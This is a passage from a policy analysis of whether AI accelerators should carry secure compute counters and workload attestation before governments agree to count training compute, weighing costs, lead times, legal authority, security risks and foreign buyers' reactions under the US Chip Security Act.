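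Replacing the chips that the verifier can find would cost at most the price of new ones, which is $5 billion for the example fleet at $50,000 per accelerator. The real loss would be smaller, because newer chips do more work and the old ones would have needed replacing eventually. An operator that retires chips after three years of a five-year useful life loses two-fifths of their value, or $2 billion for the fleet. The operator could recover some of this by selling the old chips, but they would still be uncounted at their new address. A replacement programme would therefore have to destroy them or track the buyers.

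It would often be cheaper to keep the chips and move them into the slow-linked pods described earlier, where they could still run inference but not join a large training run.

#### How long new chips take to arrive

O'Gara and colleagues write that the cost and lead time of hardware mechanisms still need investigation. The published planning figures are 18 months to 4 years for development, followed by about 4 years for wide deployment. A programme that started in January 2027 would reach wide deployment between mid-2032 and January 2035.

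Meanwhile, operators keep buying chips without the new functions. Suppose that total AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, that every chip made after a certain date has the provisions and that operators keep all their old chips. After *t* years, the old chips' share of the total is

1 / 2.5^*t*

which is 6.4% after three years and 2.6% after four. The growth rate is an assumption, so the table shows two others as well.

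| Annual growth in total capacity | Old chips' share three years after the change | Old chips' share four years after the change | Growth in capacity without provisions during 18 months of development | Growth in capacity without provisions during 4 years of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12.5% | 6.3% | 2.8-fold | 16-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 6.4% | 2.6% | 4-fold | 39-fold |
| 3-fold | 3.7% | 1.2% | 5.2-fold | 81-fold |

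The falling share makes the problem look smaller than it is. Suppose the example fleet is the entire stock on the day of the change. Three years later, the stock has grown to the equivalent of about 1.56 million old chips, and the original 100,000 are only 6.4% of it. But they can still perform 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for 120 runs at the EU threshold.

The limit on a hidden run is a fixed number of FLOP, so it does not grow with the stock. The verifier can still leave unexplained only as much work as 800 of the old chips could do, which is now 0.05% of the total instead of 0.8%. However much the stock grows, the old chips will stop mattering only when operators retire them, or if regulators raise the limit far enough.

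The last two columns show the effect of a slow start. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, chips without the provisions will total four times today's capacity when the first new chips ship after 18 months of development, and 39 times after four years. Development time therefore matters far more than the size of the existing stock, though a firmware update or a retrofit could bring some of the chips made in the meantime into the accounting.

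### New rules and exempt chips

A government may also have to change the law. The hardware rule in the June 2026 amendment covers only location mechanisms, so it would not by itself prevent a requirement for a new counter. If Congress adopted a broader version that ruled out all physical changes, the Commerce Department would need new authority to require anything more than firmware. That authority would depend on another bill passing, so nobody can reliably predict when it would come.

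Even with sufficient authority, officials would have to write a second set of rules that settled, for example, how to weight operations on short numbers and who may read the logs. Under the June text, the Secretary could take until December 2030 to require an enhancement identified in the first study. If manufacturers waited for that rule before starting development, the new chips would first ship between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 and be widely deployed between mid-2036 and the end of 2038. As Rehman notes, the bill's deadlines are upper limits, so the department could move much faster.

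The Bureau of Industry and Security would need staff to attend repairs and investigate gaps in usage logs. The ten extra staff in CBO's estimate would not be available for this, because they would process licences and write rules and reports about diversion. The administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald judge that even this would not close the gap between the bureau's duties and its resources. Accredited private auditors could take on some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

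Chips in the United States are the largest legal gap, because the June amendment ties its requirements to exports. If the requirements were extended to American data centres, CBO would presumably treat a duty to fit new equipment as a private-sector mandate, since American companies do not need an export licence to buy chips at home. A retrofit costing 5% of the example fleet's value would come to $250 million for one operator alone, above the current $214 million threshold.

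Exempting domestic chips would be cheaper for American companies, but no treaty partner could then verify those companies' claims about their total training compute. The exemption would also weaken compute accounting for operators with sites in several countries. A company could account for every operation on its accelerators in Japan and still complete a 10^25 FLOP run on 800 uncounted ones in Virginia.

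## The argument for including the provisions before counting is agreed

Governments could avoid some of these later costs if manufacturers added the missing provisions before anyone agreed to count compute. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) make a broader version of this argument for their flexible governance hardware. They argue that nobody can predict which AI rules governments will want, so the hardware should come first and the rules can follow. They point out that, only two years before the report, few people would have seen a reason for governments to hold a global summit on AI safety or to set up their own safety institutes.

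Applied to the four provisions, the argument has five premises:

1. Governments may later want to count training compute.
2. A location-only mandate will not by itself lead manufacturers to add the provisions.
3. Manufacturers cannot add some of the provisions to chips they have already made.
4. Including the provisions now costs less than the expected cost of lacking them.
5. Including them will not sink the location mandate.

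The argument holds for a provision only if all five premises are true of that provision, so it could succeed for a secure monotonic counter and fail for workload attestation.

### Premise 1: governments may want to count

Critics of compute thresholds argue that training compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less of it. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would take only 1.25 × 10^24 in 2029. One critic whom Ansari cites already calls the EU's threshold "structurally obsolete", because developers can now produce open-weight models (which anyone can download) with strong reasoning for a fraction of their predecessors' compute.

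Some of a model's ability also comes from computation during use. A model can do more without further training by writing out its reasoning, or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Fine-tuning also adds little to the training compute count, typically less than 1% of the original training compute.

Developers are also learning to train over long distances. By April 2026, according to Ansari, startups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. One such run, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the largest models. If they can, Ansari thinks that within a decade outsiders could lose the ability to detect large training runs.

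Training across distant sites is less of a problem for a count made inside the chip, because the counter works wherever the chip is. The verifier would still need workload attestation to link the sites' shares of a training run.

The efficiency problem is harder to solve. EU law allows officials to update the threshold but gives no formula for doing so. The growth of training runs is a reason to raise it to 10^26, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. A much lower threshold would cover many harmless projects, and Ansari cites a warning that thresholds low enough to catch miniaturised AI systems would disrupt a good deal of academic and business work. Updating the threshold can therefore keep it useful for the largest runs, but probably not for every dangerous model.

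Counting could also help enforce rules that have no training threshold. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to chips. Eastland describes it in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* as a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from clusters that could train advanced models. A proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the department authority over remote chip rentals, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A location check cannot detect a forbidden rental, because the chip never moves. A signed count would show how much work the rented chips did, and an auditor could compare it with the cloud company's customer records. If a government later wanted to limit the computation that models use to answer questions, the same counter would measure that too.

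Governments can also lose interest. The US executive order that required developers to report large training runs lasted only from October 2023 to January 2025. The premise is still plausible, because it requires only that governments *may* want to count. How likely they are to do so matters more for the cost comparison in premise 4.

### Premise 2: a location mandate will not produce the provisions

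An exporter could probably comply with the June 2026 text with audits or existing chip functions. Supporters of the Act do not ask for more at this stage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but says such hardware would probably need much more research. In the meantime, it favours pings that use the confidential computing functions already on the chip.

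Manufacturers might add the provisions anyway, because customers who want to keep their data private already pay for similar functions. Nvidia built its location feature on confidential computing, according to TRT World. Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs, which Hopper did not, and Nvidia made that change when no location mandate was in force. Petrie and colleagues describe their proposal as an improved and extended form of confidential computing.

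But a customer who pays for privacy does not want the same things as a verifier. A company that rents a GPU wants protection from the cloud provider, and has little reason to want a record of its work that it cannot erase. Nvidia's full confidential mode even turns off the performance counters. Chipmakers can also withdraw such functions, as Intel did with SGX's trusted time on Linux.

The premise is therefore strongest for protected storage that holds a lifetime total and for locks on the activity counters. It is weak for attestation keys and encrypted links, which manufacturers already supply for commercial reasons.

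### Premise 3: some provisions cannot be added later

New firmware cannot add durable protected storage, hardware locks or encryption circuits to a chip. The objection is that a verifier may not need them in the chip, because sealed servers and network taps can perform some of the same functions from outside.

A rival state might even prefer the outside equipment. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from governments. Altering finished chips one by one would be too slow to matter, but a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture would affect a whole production run. Chinese inspectors would have to consider whether an American counter had been designed to undercount in American data centres, and US inspectors would have the same doubt about a counter designed by Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. Cankaya designed the network taps described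 earlier to avoid this problem.

Petrie and colleagues hope to make the chip itself trustworthy to both sides. They would publish the full design, have each side monitor the supply chain through random inspections, and let the owner compile the firmware from public code. In 2024 they were still uncertain how much security this could achieve. Their prototype used off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit and was not meant to meet all the security requirements. A counter inside an otherwise secret commercial GPU would fall well short of their conditions for trust.

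The premise is true, but it matters most when the verifier trusts the manufacturer. In a treaty between rivals, a signed compute total from the chip would probably serve only to cross-check measurements from outside equipment.

### Premise 4: including them now is cheaper

The cost comparison is an inequality. A provision is worth including if

*C* < *p* × *L*

where *C* is the cost of including it in a chip now, *p* is the probability that a verifier will need it during the chip's life and accept its evidence, and *L* is the later cost it would avoid.

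For a $50,000 accelerator, a retrofit that met Cankaya's targets would cost $500 (1% of the price) or $5,000 (10%). Retiring the chip after three years of a five-year life would lose $20,000 of its value. The table shows the most it would be worth spending per chip now to avoid each cost.

| Later cost avoided per chip | If *p* is 5% | If *p* is 20% | If *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $25 | $100 | $250 |
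| $5,000 | $250 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| $20,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 |

All three inputs are uncertain, and nobody appears to have published a full estimate of any of them for these provisions.

The cost of the silicon may be the easiest part of *C* to estimate. Designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million on a 5-nanometre manufacturing process and is projected to cost more than $700 million at 3 nanometres, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If the provisions added 5% to the cost of a $700 million design, the extra $35 million would come to $35 per chip over a million chips. Petrie's metering blocks would take up less than 1% of the chip.

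Secure manufacturing also adds a cost, although the price of an AI accelerator makes it easier to absorb. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, the chipmaker Infineon calculated in 2020 that programming and testing chips in isolated secure rooms to embed location tracking would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. It dropped the idea. An extra $3 would be 0.006% of the price of a $50,000 accelerator.

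Lost speed could cost far more. A provision that slowed the accelerator by 1% would waste about $500 of its value, as much as the cheapest retrofit in the table, so it would not be worth including to avoid that retrofit even if counting were certain. *C* also includes any sales lost to foreign competitors and any damage from new security flaws, and neither has a reliable price.

The probability *p* depends on timing as well as politics. Provisions in a chip sold in 2027 with a five-year life are useful only if counting begins by 2032. *p* also depends on who does the counting, because a verifier might not accept the chip's own evidence. If there were a 30% chance that governments would want to count in time, but the verifier rejected that evidence in half of those cases, *p* would be 15%.

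*L* varies by provision. It is close to zero for a secure clock at a connected site, because the verifier can use its own clock instead. It is much higher where an owner would have to retire a chip that lacked the provision. Waiting could also leave governments unable to require the provisions at all. Ansari warns that hardware rules depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may end before the research and rollout are complete.

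The inequality is easier to satisfy for research than for adding finished provisions to every chip. A manufacturer pays for development once, however many chips eventually use the result, and having a tested design ready would shorten the wait by up to four years if governments later decided to count. Cheap parts that do not slow the chip, such as a small amount of protected storage, may also satisfy the inequality at a modest probability. A tamper-proof enclosure or a processor that handles all the chip's traffic is much harder to justify without better estimates.

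### Premise 5: the location mandate will survive

Supporters have defended the Chip Security Act partly by stressing how little it would reveal. In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, a US advocacy group, writes that the Act "verifies where chips are, not what they compute". Supporters could not defend a mandate this way if it also required usage counters.

#### New vulnerabilities

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group that opposes the Act, objects that a security function could give attackers a way in. Manufacturers would sell the same chips to American military, government and infrastructure customers. An attacker who found a flaw could learn where those chips were or, if the function included a way to disable them, shut them down. Older chips could keep the flaw for years.

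The group compares the proposal with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. An AT&T researcher revealed a major flaw in the access system the following year. Only one commercial phone included the chip.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that location pings need only a software update, use existing authenticated channels, and cannot shut a chip down. In the Semiconductor Engineering article, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says that location verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface". He considers remote shutdown very different because someone untrusted might gain control of it.

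Under Burga's distinction, a counter that only reports a total is closer to a location check than to a kill switch. An attacker who controlled it could falsify the total or learn how busy the chip was, but could not stop the chip. A usage log reveals more about the chip's use, and an offline licence that stops the chip when it expires would carry the danger Burga describes.

Nvidia opposes kill switches and backdoors. In a statement quoted by the Taipei Times (2025), it said that embedding them in chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". In its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia objects to built-in controls that can disable GPUs without the user's knowledge and consent. Supporters answer that verification does not have to be secret. CNAS (2024) describes a system in which the user makes a claim about a chip's work and the hardware helps another party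 check it. The CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia's own statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

This last reply works better for location software than for compute accounting. The operator could decide whether to send a counter reading, but the counter would be useless if the operator could also alter the reading. Publishing the design would answer the charge of secrecy, but the chip would still contain a function designed to resist tampering by its owner.

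#### Untested mechanisms

In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposes mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Supporters have a good answer to this for location checks. The CAIS Action Fund cites both working prototypes on the H100 and Nvidia's own description of software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop".

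Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it, according to Infobae, which relays an interview with MIT Technology Review. In November 2026, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence at some overseas cloud companies, which makes the industry's doubts about location tracking harder to defend, although Nvidia has not shown how well the tool resists cheating.

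The Office of Senator Tom Cotton, the Act's Senate sponsor, concedes that "no tool is foolproof". An imperfect tool may be acceptable for a location check meant to deter smugglers, but it is less acceptable for compute accounting, because an important training run could be hidden in less than 1% of a large fleet's work.

This evidence doesn't show that the counting provisions are ready. Ansari says compute metering and workload attestation need research and development, and cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. If Congress added the provisions to the location mandate now, the association's description would fit them.

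#### Foreign buyers

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims from US experts that the chips could be tracked or disabled remotely. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator also demanded documentation and that Nvidia's chief security officer denied that any backdoor existed. The following month, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) suggested that American chips might already contain licence locks and usage monitoring.

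These suspicions arose without any mandate, so leaving the provisions out would not end them. But including the provisions would make the suspicions harder to answer, because Nvidia could no longer say that its chips had no built-in means of monitoring use. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so the direct effect on sales there may be small, and buyers in other countries matter more.

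Some US trade groups say those buyers already fear that a location requirement will expand. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council argues that even alluding to "workload verification methods" would worry friendly governments and companies, and that Chinese suppliers could then advertise their chips as free of tracking. Flynn, writing shortly before a House committee considered the bill in March 2026, said the latest version contained the phrase. It may therefore have stayed in the bill longer than the July 2025 draft suggests, but the June 2026 amendment does not contain it. TechNet, another trade group, warns that remote verification or monitoring could conflict with other countries' data sovereignty rules.

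Buyers have avoided American controls before. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. CSIS reports that, more recently, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or walked back purchases of the F-35 fighter, partly over concerns about US control through its software.

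Neither precedent closely resembles a usage counter. The satellite rules restricted sales, and Huawei's figures come from China, where US export controls already limit the competition. The CAIS Action Fund argues that China lacks the capacity to meet world demand. It adds that location checks could increase American exports, because officials could approve sales to countries they would otherwise consider too risky. A FLOP counter offers buyers this benefit only if export rules reward them for accepting it.

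The premise is therefore weak if Congress puts the counting provisions into the location mandate, but more plausible if they are introduced separately and openly after the location rules are in place.

### Middle courses

Several approaches could keep compute accounting possible without an immediate mandate for all four provisions.

| Approach | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
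| Published specification | Time to test designs, and the location mandate's timetable | Any assurance that manufacturers will use it |
| Functions built in but disabled | The ability to start counting on chips already sold | A record of work done before activation, and some buyers' trust |
| Incentives | Buyers' freedom to refuse | Coverage of operators with something to hide |
| Foster's licensing bill | The government's power to stop a diverted chip | The assurance that American chips contain no remote off-switch |

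The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, could write a specification that defines the counter's units, the durability of its storage and the format of a signed reading. CSIS recommends that NIST review the feasibility of chip-level controls before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund calls further study of location checks a delaying tactic, which is a fair concern because prototypes already exist. But someone has to do this work for compute counters before a mandate could succeed.

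A function that ships disabled needs rules about who may turn it on. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to sign each update and letting owners return at any time to a permanently approved version with minimal rules. For a compute counter, that version could stop reporting, and the verifier would treat the chip as uncounted. To avoid losing the earlier record, the counter could run from the day the chip left the factory but release its total only with the owner's consent. Either way, the manufacturer would have to disclose the function at the time of sale, because a dormant counter that buyers discovered later would confirm suspicions about hidden monitoring.

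CSIS proposes giving trusted companies simpler export conditions if they accept voluntary verification, and officials could offer the same treatment to buyers of chips with secure counters. An operator planning a hidden run would presumably decline, so incentives alone could not support a complete account of compute. But they could give manufacturers a reason to develop the counters, and a manufacturer might put the same silicon in every chip because separate designs would cost more.

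Foster has proposed the most forceful approach. His original 2025 plan combined location reporting with chips that would not start without the proper export licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The plan would have given the Commerce Department six months to write the rules, Reuters reported. The Chip Security Act covers only the location part. Foster now says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors and require each processor to verify its licence before connecting.

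The effect on compute accounting would depend on the type of licence. A licence for a fixed amount of computation would require a secure counter in every chip, and one that expired on a set date might require a protected clock. If chips only had to check for a valid licence when they connected, the bill could give the government an off-switch without adding any way to count their computation.
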